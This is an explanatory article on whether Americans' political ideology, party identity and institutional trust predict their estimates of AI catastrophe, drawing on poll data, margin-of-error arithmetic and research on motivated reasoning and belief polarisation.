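# Political Ideology and Party Identity as Predictors of AI Catastrophe Estimates

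## What the surveys measure

Since 2023, American polling firms have repeatedly asked the public whether artificial intelligence might end humanity, and several publish the answers by party or ideological group. Those figures supply much of the evidence on whether a person's politics predict their catastrophe estimates and timelines for AI. A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability, or a rating of likelihood, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A timeline is the date by which a person expects AI to reach a stated level, such as matching humans at most tasks.

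In May 2023, Ipsos polled 4,415 adults for Reuters, asking whether they agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects might be harmful enough to put the future of humankind at risk. According to a Reuters story in Daily Maverick (2023), 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. By September 2026, the pattern seemed to have reversed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

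Some of the difference between the polls probably reflects a real change over time, since YouGov's own 2023 figures had the two ideological groups within 3 points of each other. But the polls also used different methods. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and Reuters grouped them by past vote, while YouGov asked how concerned people were and grouped them by ideology. Both the wording and the grouping can affect the result. Even if a gap remains after every check, it could exist because political loyalty has distorted people's estimates, or because people who share an outlook also share factual beliefs relevant to the danger.

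### Party, ideology, libertarianism and trust

Party identity is the party a person says they belong to or lean towards. Some pollsters use past vote instead, which changes the groups slightly. A split by 2020 vote leaves out people who didn't vote that year and counts a Democrat who voted for Trump as a Trump voter. When Ipsos (2023) split the May 2023 answers by party, 67% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats agreed with the statement about humankind, a gap of 8 points. Splitting the same answers by 2020 vote gave a gap of 10 points.

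Political ideology is a person's place on a left-right scale, which in American polls usually runs from liberal to conservative. Respondents normally place themselves. Ideology overlaps heavily with party, though a conservative Democrat or a moderate Republican shows why one cannot stand in for the other. According to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* (2026), 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, compared with 58% of Republicans as a whole. (In a sample of 1,004 voters, a difference that small could easily be chance.)

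Libertarians place a high value on individual freedom from state control in economic life, personal life or both, so their views fit badly on a single left-right line. Someone who wants low taxes may also want strict drug laws, and someone who wants public ownership of the railways may oppose censorship. Perez and Dutta (2025), who analysed British attitudes to AI, therefore measured political orientation along two dimensions, left/right and libertarian/authoritarian. American polls that offer only "liberal", "moderate" and "conservative" cannot separate libertarians from others who choose the same label.

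Institutional trust is the belief that bodies such as governments, firms or scientists are competent and will act in the public interest. It is easy to confuse with party identity, because supporters of the party in power may trust the government more. But distrust of AI companies is too common to be confined to one party. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, a larger share than supports either party. People also do not necessarily trust their own party to handle AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Boston 25 News) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

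Trust also varies by institution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covered a YouGov survey in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to do it, so some voters who distrusted the executives did not support an agency either. A Republican engineer might call herself a moderate, want the state out of both her business and her private life, and trust scientists but not Congress. She would fall into a different group under each of the four measures, and if a poll recorded only her party, any effect of the other three would look like an effect of party.

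### Worry, likelihood, dates and policy

Two polls that YouGov ran in the same week of September 2026 show how much results depend on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on the other poll, concluded that views of AI did not closely follow age or partisanship. Both can be right because the two polls used different questions.

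A concern question measures how worried people are. On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned, if at all, they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It reported that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Some of that 46% may have thought extinction fairly likely, while others may have thought the chance tiny but worried because the outcome would be so terrible.

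People with different forecasts can give the same answer to a question about concern. Suppose worry equals the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A 2% chance of a loss rated at 1,000 and a 20% chance of a loss rated at 100 then both come to 20, although the probabilities differ tenfold. A concern question would also show a partisan gap if Democrats and Republicans gave AI catastrophe the same odds but Democrats were more willing to call themselves worried.

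Later that month, YouGov ran a follow-up with 1,000 adult citizens that allows a direct comparison of concern and perceived likelihood. It presented AI alongside eight other possible causes of human extinction. For AI, it first asked how likely the outcome was, then asked about concern, skipping the 10% who had called the outcome impossible. The columns below show the share of all respondents who were at least somewhat concerned about each threat and the share who thought it at least somewhat likely, for the threats where YouGov gave both figures.

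| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth of nine threats for concern, behind a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%) and the two kinds of war, and seventh for likelihood. The two measures differed much more for an act of God, which 62% thought likely but only 42% were concerned about, presumably because some believers do not dread it. Slightly more people were concerned about AI than thought the outcome likely, so at least a few were worried about something they did not expect.

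The follow-up also shows that groups can differ much more in concern than in how likely they think an outcome is. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of 33 points. When YouGov asked whether humanity was likely to end within the next decade, 30% of the younger group and 13% of the older group said it was, a gap of 17 points. Treating the concern figures as forecasts would nearly double the apparent disagreement between age groups, and the same mistake is possible when comparing parties.

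Likelihood questions are closer to a forecast, but how close depends largely on the verb. In the survey that Axios covered, three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI "could eventually" pose a threat to the existence of the human race. A person who puts the chance at 1% can agree with that. Fewer people agreed when pollsters asked about more than a possibility. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of voters in that poll placed AI among their two most important issues, so even a stated expectation of extinction is weak evidence of what influences a person's vote.

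When a survey offers several levels of risk, the gap between left and right depends on which answers are combined. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico in September 2026, grouping respondents by their 2024 presidential vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a "significant" risk raises the totals to 43% on the left and 34% on the right, a gap of 9 points. Including "moderate" as well raises them to 72% and 61%, a gap of 11 points.

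Asking for a numerical probability avoids some of the ambiguity of verbal answers. "Likely" may mean 30% to one person and 70% to another, but if respondents give a figure between 0 and 100, an analyst can compare group averages and see whether they are closer to 2% or 40%. However, many people are not used to thinking in probabilities, and they often answer "50" when they mean "no idea". The public polls described here all used words, so they can show that one group is more inclined than another to expect a catastrophe, but not what odds either group has in mind.

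Survey data on timelines are even scarcer. Our World in Data describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare and follows a question that YouGov repeats twice a year on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, with no date specified. Questions about pace don't measure timelines either. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but "too fast" is a judgement on the speed of progress. Someone who expects machines to match humans by 2028 and looks forward to it would not choose that answer.

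Answers to policy questions, such as those about a pause or a new regulator, depend the most on things other than perceived risk. Respondents have to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of the remedy and decide whether the people applying it are competent. In the May 2023 Ipsos survey, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, but fewer of them (57% against 70%) wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a financial penalty. The most likely reason is that the penalty raised an older dispute about business and the state. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's account of focus groups, reports that some liberals who were receptive to specific rules still feared that companies would flout them or that government would enforce them incompetently. Focus groups cannot show how common that view is, but these show that a person can doubt a regulation without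 doubting the danger.

### How to read a partisan gap

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how two parties or ideological groups answer the same question. Its margin of error is larger than the poll's reported margin, which applies to the whole sample, because each group is smaller than that sample and the gap includes the sampling error of both groups. The reported margin is therefore too small for judging the gap, though readers often use it that way.

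For two independent random samples, the 95% margin on a difference is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in them. Take 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, with answers near 50%. The sum under the root is 0.25/300 + 0.25/300, its square root is about 0.041, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.08, or 8 points. A 3-point gap in such a poll is compatible with anything from an 11-point lead for one group to a 5-point lead for the other, so it shows nothing about which group is more worried. A 17-point gap implies a true difference of somewhere between 9 and 25 points.

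Weighting widens the margin of error. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, which reduces precision by an amount they express as a design effect. The sample in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) was 1,320 adults, which would give a margin of 2.7 points if everyone counted equally. The design effect was 1.67, and multiplying the margin by its square root gives the published 3.48 points. The same design effect would widen the 8-point margin in the worked example to a little over 10 points, so a 17-point gap would still be well outside the margin, but a 9-point gap no longer would.

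Larger samples can detect smaller differences. With 6,000 people in each group, the unweighted margin of error on the difference is below 2 points, so a 3-point gap would be small but real. The Ipsos survey falls in between, with intervals of plus or minus 2.6 points for Democrats and 3.0 for Republicans. These combine to about 4 points on the difference, half the 8-point gap it found.

Comparing gaps over time takes even more data, because a change in a gap combines the sampling errors of four groups. If two polls each had 300 people per side, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points before weighting. A shift from a 3-point conservative lead to a 17-point liberal lead would be a 20-point change, which exceeds that margin.

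"Don't know" answers can also hide a difference between groups. In the Ipsos survey, 60% of independents and 59% of Democrats agreed that AI may put humankind at risk, but 22% of independents had no opinion, compared with 14% of Democrats. Among people who took a side, 76% of independents agreed, much closer to the Republicans' 78% than to the Democrats' 69%.

This arithmetic assumes that the pollster selected people at random, which many online polls do not do. YouGov selects respondents from a panel of volunteers. Ipsos, which also recruits online, states that ordinary margins of error do not apply to such polls and publishes a "credibility interval" instead. Weighting by party or past vote can give a sample the right proportion of Republicans, but Republicans who join online panels may still feel differently about AI from those who never would.

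## What a correlation between politics and forecasts could mean

Suppose a poll large enough to rule out chance finds that Democrats give AI catastrophe a higher probability than Republicans do. At least five things could explain the gap. Political preference or loyalty may have moved people's numbers, which is value contamination. The two groups may hold different factual beliefs that bear on the risk, such as how well governments control dangerous technology. They may trust different sources, and so draw different lessons from the same news. Some other characteristic, such as age, sex, education or religion, may influence both a person's party and their estimate. Or people may be answering expressively, to show loyalty or displeasure, without fully believing what they say. (Who ends up in the sample can also create a gap or hide one, which matters most in surveys of specialists.)

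Several of these explanations can be true at once, but it matters which has the largest effect. If loyalty shaped the estimates, they are poor evidence about AI, and anyone judging the danger should discount them. If different factual beliefs shaped them, the two sides have a real disagreement that better evidence could narrow.

### Different beliefs about institutions

Take two invented people, Ruth and Tom. Both think there is a 0.5 chance that someone builds AI able to take over, and a 0.4 chance that the goals of such an AI would then conflict with ours. They disagree only about what happens next. Ruth thinks the chance that institutions fail to correct the problem is 0.2, while Tom puts it at 0.8. Multiplying the three steps gives their catastrophe estimates:

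Ruth: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

Tom: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16%

Tom's estimate is four times Ruth's even though they agree about everything technical, and neither of them has let a wish affect the sum.

Views about institutions often correlate with politics, but the direction isn't obvious. A libertarian might distrust regulators because they seem slow and badly informed, while a socialist might distrust them because companies could capture them. A progressive might think regulation usually works, while a conservative might trust courts and customers to punish firms that sell dangerous products. A survey could therefore find no difference between the forecasts of left and right even if beliefs about institutions caused much of the variation within each side.

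Alternatively, Ruth might share all of Tom's beliefs, which imply 16%, and still settle on 4% because a higher figure would strengthen the case for regulations she dislikes. If a poll recorded only her final estimate, researchers could not tell whether she reached it this way or because she trusts institutions. Asking about each step separately would help, since a biased final estimate might not match the product of her other answers.

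But party loyalty can also affect the beliefs behind a forecast. *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (Hrishikesh Joshi, 2020) quotes Geoffrey Cohen, whose 2003 experiments found that people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on which party they thought supported it. Cohen concluded that the party's position worked partly by changing what people assumed the policy would do, though his participants denied that it had influenced them. So if beliefs about institutions explain a partisan gap in AI estimates, we still need to know where those beliefs came from. A person might trust regulators because she has looked at their record with aircraft or nuclear plants, or because other people in her party trust them.

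### Different sources

People who start with the same estimate can also end up with different ones after hearing the same news. Suppose Clara and Omar both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and then a well-known AI researcher warns publicly that one is coming. How much each should change their estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a warning if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of such a warning if none is.

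Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to apply here using odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Clara thinks researchers would be four times as likely to issue this warning if the danger were real as if it were not, so she multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 4 and gets 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Omar thinks researchers would issue it either way, because alarming predictions attract attention and funding. His likelihood ratio is 1, so his estimate stays at 5%.

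More warnings would widen the gap. If Clara gave two further warnings the same ratio and treated all three as independent, her estimate would rise to about 46% and then 77%, while Omar's would remain at 5%. She would be wrong to treat them as independent if all three researchers were relying on the same report. Someone who thought that companies only advertise dangers when they know their products are harmless might use a ratio of 0.5, and a single warning from a company would lower that person's estimate from 5% to 2.6%.

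Omar's distrust may be well founded, for instance if the same researcher has raised false alarms before. He may also discount warnings from people in the other party. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) describes how this could happen without party loyalty. People who want only the truth may give more credit to members of their own party because they infer that those members are more likely to be right. The inference is reasonable if being right about other political questions is a sign of being right about AI, but it is hard to see why a sound view of tax policy would help anyone forecast how AI systems will behave.

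### Shared causes and expressive answers

A third factor, such as age, could produce a partisan gap. In YouGov's 2023 follow-up, concern about extinction differed by 33 points between the youngest and oldest adults. If the share of supporters under 30 were 10 points higher in one party than in the other, the share aged 65 and over were 10 points lower, and people of the same age held the same views whatever their party, the parties would differ by about 3 points (0.10 × 33). Age could therefore easily explain a small gap, but not one like the 17 points between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's 2026 poll. Differences in sex, education and religion could add to the gap that age produces.

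Analysts usually deal with confounding by comparing people who are alike in age, sex and other traits. But they can adjust for too much. Some people choose a church that suits their politics, so controlling for religion can remove part of the effect of politics. Religion may also affect forecasts through a factual belief, since someone who is sure that God will decide when the world ends has a reason to give AI catastrophe a very low probability.

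Expressive responding makes a survey answer an unreliable report of what the respondent believes. A 2019 review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, cites a poll in which many more Democrats than Republicans claimed to believe that George W. Bush had allowed the September 11 attacks because he wanted a war. It is hard to know how many of them really believed it. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, the political scientist John Bullock says that partisan gaps on factual questions collapse when a survey gives people even slight encouragement to answer "I don't know". Many people who gave their party's preferred answer apparently had no firm belief on the subject.

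Few members of the public can have a firm belief about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so their answers could easily express party loyalty instead. But people can only answer out of loyalty if they know which answer fits their party, and in the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

### Why disagreement is weak evidence of bias

Politics could bias a sincere estimate mainly through what psychologists call "motivated reasoning", in which people steer their thinking, usually without noticing, towards a conclusion they want. Some of the evidence comes from interviewing the same people repeatedly over time. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, used such interviews to argue that party loyalty shapes how Americans see political figures and events, including events that both sides might be expected to describe alike. He was arguing against the view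 that party identity is simply a running total of a person's judgements of how the parties have performed.

In a 2009 article, Bullock concluded that disagreement among partisans "is never clear evidence of bias", because people who follow Bayes' theorem perfectly need not agree more as they learn. Researchers have often assumed that two groups who see the same events and reason properly should come to agree, and so have treated a failure to agree as a sign of bias. Bullock called this a misunderstanding of the theorem.

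In an invented example, one forecaster firmly expects human-level AI in 2050, and another expects it in 2040 but is very unsure. Both read a study that points to 2028, and they trust it equally. The unsure forecaster gives the study as much weight as her earlier view and moves to 2034. The confident one gives his earlier view ten times the weight of the study and moves to 2048. Both moved in the same direction and by the proper amount, but the gap between them grew from 10 years to 14. Enough further evidence would bring these two together, though that isn't guaranteed in every case. In his dissertation, Bullock (2007) found that lasting disagreement conflicts with the most widely used Bayesian model but is compatible with others.

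He also argued there that Bayes' theorem is inadequate as a standard of rationality because it is compatible with so many ways of thinking about politics. A Bayesian explanation of a partisan gap therefore shows that the gap could have arisen without bias, but not whether it did.

People can even change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, without reasoning badly. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree on what the board shows and on what good chess looks like, and differ only in their assumption about who is playing white.

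Jern and colleagues applied this idea to the best-known experiment on the subject. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime and opponents less so. Lord and his colleagues attributed this to biased processing. In the alternative model, a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. She also thinks that when the experts are wrong, their bias can distort the studies. She therefore has reason to attribute the unfavourable study to bias and take the favourable one seriously. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with mirror-image beliefs goes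 from 20% to about 12%.

Scott Plous's 1991 study of nuclear power is closer to the case of AI. Supporters and opponents read identical accounts of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged the technology by whether the safeguards held, whereas opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. An AI accident that engineers contained could divide people in the same way, and neither reading would be clearly unreasonable.

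Jern and colleagues ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, using only models in which divergence is possible. The same evidence moved the two reasoners' beliefs further apart in about 5% to 12% of trials. They claimed that the earlier experiments could not rule out their explanations of the results, but not that those explanations were correct.

In standard Bayesian models, a person's current estimate must equal her own best guess of what she will rationally think later. A student who knows that four years among left-wing friends will leave her more worried about AI should therefore be more worried already. If she isn't, and her view then changes as she foresaw, she is irrational by the standard theory. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, thinks that people often do change their minds in such predictable ways, that this can be rational, and that the standard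 assumptions are wrong. But anyone who keeps those assumptions has to treat predictable drift towards the views of one's friends as evidence of a mistake.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common experimental designs often fail to avoid these difficulties, even though researchers decide at random who sees what. In one, which they call outcome switching, everyone reads about the same research methods, but some people learn that the results favoured their side and others that the results went against it. In the other, everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. Either design isolates motivation only if the random assignment changes nothing else that affects people's reasoning, and Tappin and colleagues argue that it usually changes something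 else as well.

An experiment can produce a pattern that looks like motivated reasoning even when people are only judging new information by what they already believe. Suppose people read a report on how often AI companies' safety controls fail. Half are told that the controls fail often and half that they rarely do. Tom, who already expects institutions to fail, would find the first version more believable even if he had no political loyalties, because it fits what he believes. Now suppose the report stays the same but carries the name of either a Democratic or a Republican senator. A reader who thinks Democrats are more honest about technology has an ordinary reason to trust the Democratic version more.

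Tappin and colleagues point to other designs that are better suited to the question. Others share their doubts. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research as a whole does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable, citing work that includes a 2019 review by James Druckman and Mary McGrath. Writing about climate change, Druckman and McGrath argued that people who want an accurate answer, but differ in which evidence they find credible, can end up as divided as people who are defending a conclusion they already hold.

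### The case from cultural cognition

The most developed case on the other side comes from Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his collaborators. Their research grew out of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's theory of risk. According to Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the theory's basic premise is that people form beliefs about dangers that reflect and reinforce their commitment to a particular way of ordering society. Someone who values free enterprise, for example, might resist the claim that an industry is dangerous, because accepting it would invite restrictions on that industry.

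In Kahan's account, people mainly protect their place in a group. He wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project that few people define themselves by an ideology, but the people they are close to tend to share politically significant values, so a person's political outlook is a decent proxy for these group ties. An ordinary citizen's opinion about AI has practically no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, but an opinion that offends her friends could hurt her standing with them.

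Kahan's strongest evidence concerns people who are good at reasoning. In a 2013 experiment by Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, participants interpreted a table of figures, which the researchers presented to some as a test of a skin cream and to others as a test of a gun ban. As Joshi summarises the results, liberals and conservatives were about equally prone to misread data in favour of what they already believed, and polarisation tended to increase with numerical skill. It should have decreased if partisans disagreed about risks because they were careless or knew too little. People seemed to calculate carefully only when a quick reading would have gone against their views. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016) took findings of this kind to mean that people use all their mental resources to form beliefs that protect their identity.

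This is good evidence against carelessness as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against honest differences in prior belief, because the gun-ban version of the task uses an outcome-switching design. People have a reason to double-check a result that contradicts what they already believe, whether or not their identity is at stake, and numerate people are the ones able to find the error. To rule out prior belief as the explanation, researchers would need to measure participants' beliefs about gun control beforehand, separately from their politics.

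Kahan's theory, if it is right, applies only to risks on which a person's position shows which political side they are on, such as climate change and gun control. For most of the public, an AI catastrophe estimate would have to start showing this before they had a reason to defend it. The theory would then predict a widening gap between the parties, with the best-informed partisans furthest apart.

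### Holding the whole package

Joshi starts his own argument with nine political questions, including abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and carbon taxes, that seem to have little to do with one another. A view on abortion, for example, does not commit anyone to a view on the minimum wage. Yet when Simon Cullen surveyed 406 online workers in 2018, their political identification correlated with their answers to all nine questions, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.58 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A single left-right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation across the nine.

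If one side is right about everything the parties dispute, the other side is wrong about all of it. Ignorance doesn't normally make people consistently wrong. Members of the public guessing on a hard physics test with two options for each question would get about half the answers right, and getting nearly all of them wrong would take some systematic cause. Joshi calls people who are consistently wrong "anti-reliable", and argues that it is hard to explain how millions of voters could be anti-reliable about many unrelated subjects. It is more plausible that both sides got their beliefs from something other than the truth, such as social pressure or a one-sided selection of evidence. Anyone who holds a party's full set of views should therefore be less confident in them.

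A single mistake can make someone consistently wrong about related questions. In Joshi's example, an engineer who uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity gets every calculation about the landing wrong. For the same reason, he exempts libertarians, Marxists and others whose opinions might follow from one core principle. A libertarian who thinks the state is bad at nearly everything will expect it to handle AI badly too. She may be wrong, but the consistency of her opinions isn't evidence that she took them from a party.

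Defenders of partisans can reply that the issues are connected, perhaps because one side cares more about helping the worst off. Joshi answers that such a principle doesn't settle the factual disputes, since two people who both want to help the poor can disagree about whether a minimum wage does. He thinks the most promising reply draws on Jonathan Haidt's research in moral psychology, which found that liberals respond mostly to care and fairness, while conservatives respond about equally to those and to loyalty, authority and sanctity. If those last three lead people astray, conservatives would be consistently wrong on the disputed questions, and if they are guides to moral truth, liberals would be. But Joshi doubts that Haidt's questionnaire measures the differences fairly, since it tests for a sense of sanctity by asking about things such as the value of chastity.

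In *The Rational Partisan*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that opinions can cluster without anyone being anti-reliable, meaning right less often than chance. In his model everyone is somewhat better than chance on each question, with, for example, a 60% chance of being right. Some people think for themselves, and others copy all the opinions of a randomly chosen leader. An independent thinker has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten questions right (0.6 to the tenth power). But all-correct is still the most likely single set of answers, so in a large population the independent thinkers form a cluster around the truth. Other clusters form around leaders, who are right about 60% of the questions. With two clusters, a person at the core of one has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, so in this model belonging to a cluster is evidence that a person's opinions are right.

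Hedden's model is less reassuring about individual disputed questions. Where the two clusters disagree and nothing indicates which of them formed around the truth, the model implies that a person's confidence in her answer should fall from 60% to about 50%. Hedden and Joshi therefore give similar advice about any particular dispute to someone whose only evidence is the pattern of opinion. Hedden adds that direct evidence about the question can justify more confidence, and Joshi accepts that two people who have seen different evidence can both be rational in holding opposite packages of beliefs. Hedden suspects that his model is unrealistic in many respects. It assumes that independent thinkers make independent errors, which is a strong assumption for people who read the same newspapers.

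Neither argument was designed for probabilities. Ruth at 4% and Tom at 16% both think a catastrophe is unlikely, and no single outcome would prove one of them right. But Joshi's reasoning does suggest a check. If people's AI estimates correlate with their views on institutional competence but not with their views on abortion, a shared factual belief is a good explanation. If the estimates correlate just as strongly with views on abortion, people are probably adopting them along with their other political views, through either party loyalty or shared sources.

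### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can also compare Democrats and Republicans who have the same level of institutional trust. If the gap in their forecasts is smaller than the gap between the parties overall, different beliefs about institutions or sources become more likely explanations. But if people trust the government because their own party is running it, controlling for trust would also hide an effect of party loyalty.

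A change of governing party is a natural but ambiguous test of why politics and forecasts correlate. The gap between the parties appears to have reversed between the 2023 and 2026 polls, a period that included such a change. Party loyalty or expressive answers could cause a reversal, but so could a sincere belief that the new administration will handle AI worse than the old one did.

Paying people for accurate answers should reduce expressive responding, although nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. Showing a randomly chosen group a party cue, such as a statement of where a party's leaders stand, should change the answers of people who are loyal to that party, but also of people who think its leaders are well informed. Party cues seem to work partly because people lack other information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party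 cue influence* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not.

The table shows how we would expect a partisan gap, or people's estimates, to change under each explanation if only that explanation applied.

| Explanation | Analysts control for trust | The governing party changes | Researchers pay for accuracy | Researchers randomise a party cue |
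|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or loyalty | Gap remains, unless loyalty also determines trust | Gap may shrink or reverse, especially if the parties change position on AI | Gap mostly remains, because people believe their answers | Estimates move towards the position of a person's own party |
| Shared factual belief about institutions | Gap shrinks, if the survey asks about the relevant institutions | Gap changes if the belief concerns the current government, and remains if it concerns governments in general | Gap remains | Little change, unless the cue contains relevant facts |
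| Trust in different sources | Gap shrinks, if the survey asks about the people issuing the warnings | Gap changes only if different people start issuing or dismissing warnings | Gap remains | Estimates move towards the party a person finds credible, and move less when she has other information |
| Age, sex, education or religion | Little change, but gap shrinks when analysts control for the characteristic itself | Gap remains | Gap remains | No change |
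| Expressive responding | Gap remains, unless the answers about trust are expressive too | Gap may reverse quickly | Gap shrinks | Stated answers move towards the party's position, and move less when accuracy pays |

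## Single surveys of the American public

Most polls that report a partisan gap compare all Democrats with all Republicans, so the gap includes any effect of age, sex, education or religion. Two surveys, from April 2023 and October 2025, took more account of these traits, and neither found that politics strongly predicted how people saw the dangers of AI. Pollsters found wider gaps in 2026, but the size of the gap varied greatly with the question, and questions about extinction did not produce the largest gaps.

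### Surveys that take other traits into account

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults recruited through Prolific, an online pool of study participants. Such a pool doesn't match the population, so the researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification. They estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education and party. They then predicted the answers of each type of person, such as a Democratic woman in her thirties with a degree, and averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of such people in the country.

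Weighting corrects for overrepresenting some groups in the sample, but it doesn't separate party from the traits that go with it. If Democrats are younger than Republicans, a weighted estimate for Democrats will reflect their age as well as their politics.

Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50. An estimated 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities noted that older people were less inclined to see any chance of extinction, but did not mention a difference between the parties. It also found that worry about AI in daily life varied little across demographic groups, with 72% worrying only a little or not at all. It did point out party differences on other questions, so any gap on extinction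 was probably small, though a published figure would be stronger evidence than the lack of a comment.

Party mattered more when people had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, so these figures don't show that Republicans thought AI was twice as dangerous. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. If the Democrat puts climate change at 4% and the Republican puts every other cause below 2%, only the Republican will choose AI. One commenter on the report suspected that some people were picking what a "good person" on their side is supposed to pick. If so, part of the difference reflected party loyalty rather than beliefs about extinction.

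People might also hide a fear of AI to avoid seeming foolish, or exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the public thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, somewhat above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. People may have understated their own fears, or just overestimated other people's. The comparison can't show whether Democrats and Republicans misreported their views in different directions.

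The 2025 survey, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, measured politics in more detail. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, including misinformation, job losses and superintelligence. People rated their concern about each from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and the 16 ratings were averaged to measure overall concern.

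A regression then estimated how well twelve traits predicted that average. Three were political: how conservative people were in general, on fiscal matters and on social matters. The others included age, gender, education, income, religiosity and self-reported knowledge of AI. Only being a woman and being spiritual had statistically significant effects of any size, and the twelve traits together explained 8% of the variance.

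### What 8% of the variance means

Variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance. Suppose the standard deviation of overall concern is 1 point. If we know nothing about a person, our best guess is the average score, and we will typically be wrong by about 1 point. If we know all twelve traits, including age, gender, income, religion and politics, and they explain 8% of the variance, the variance of our errors falls to 0.92. The typical error is then √0.92, or about 0.96 points, which is only about 4% smaller.

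Even that may be an overestimate, because in a sample of this size we would expect twelve traits unrelated to AI to explain about 3% of the variance by chance (12 divided by 402).

Political identification predicts opinion on ordinary party issues much better than it predicts concern about AI. In the 2018 survey that Joshi used, politics alone accounted for 23% to 34% of the variation (the squared correlation) on each of the nine disputed issues. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not been politicised "yet".

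A trait that explains little of the variance can still produce a large partisan gap. Suppose half of a sample is liberal and half conservative, and about half of all respondents are worried about AI. The correlation between ideology and worry then roughly equals the gap between the two groups. A gap of 17 points, like the one YouGov found in September 2026, gives a correlation of 0.17 and explains about 3% of the variance. Explaining 8% would take a gap of 28 points. One could fairly call 17 points a wide divide and still call ideology a weak predictor, because each group would contain almost as much disagreement as the whole sample.

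Some of the remaining variance may be noise. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the same people's views on AI's impact on the country, measured about four months apart, correlated at only 0.64. No trait can predict the part of an answer that changes at random from one interview to the next. Averaging 16 ratings, as Clearer Thinking did, should remove some but not all of this noise.

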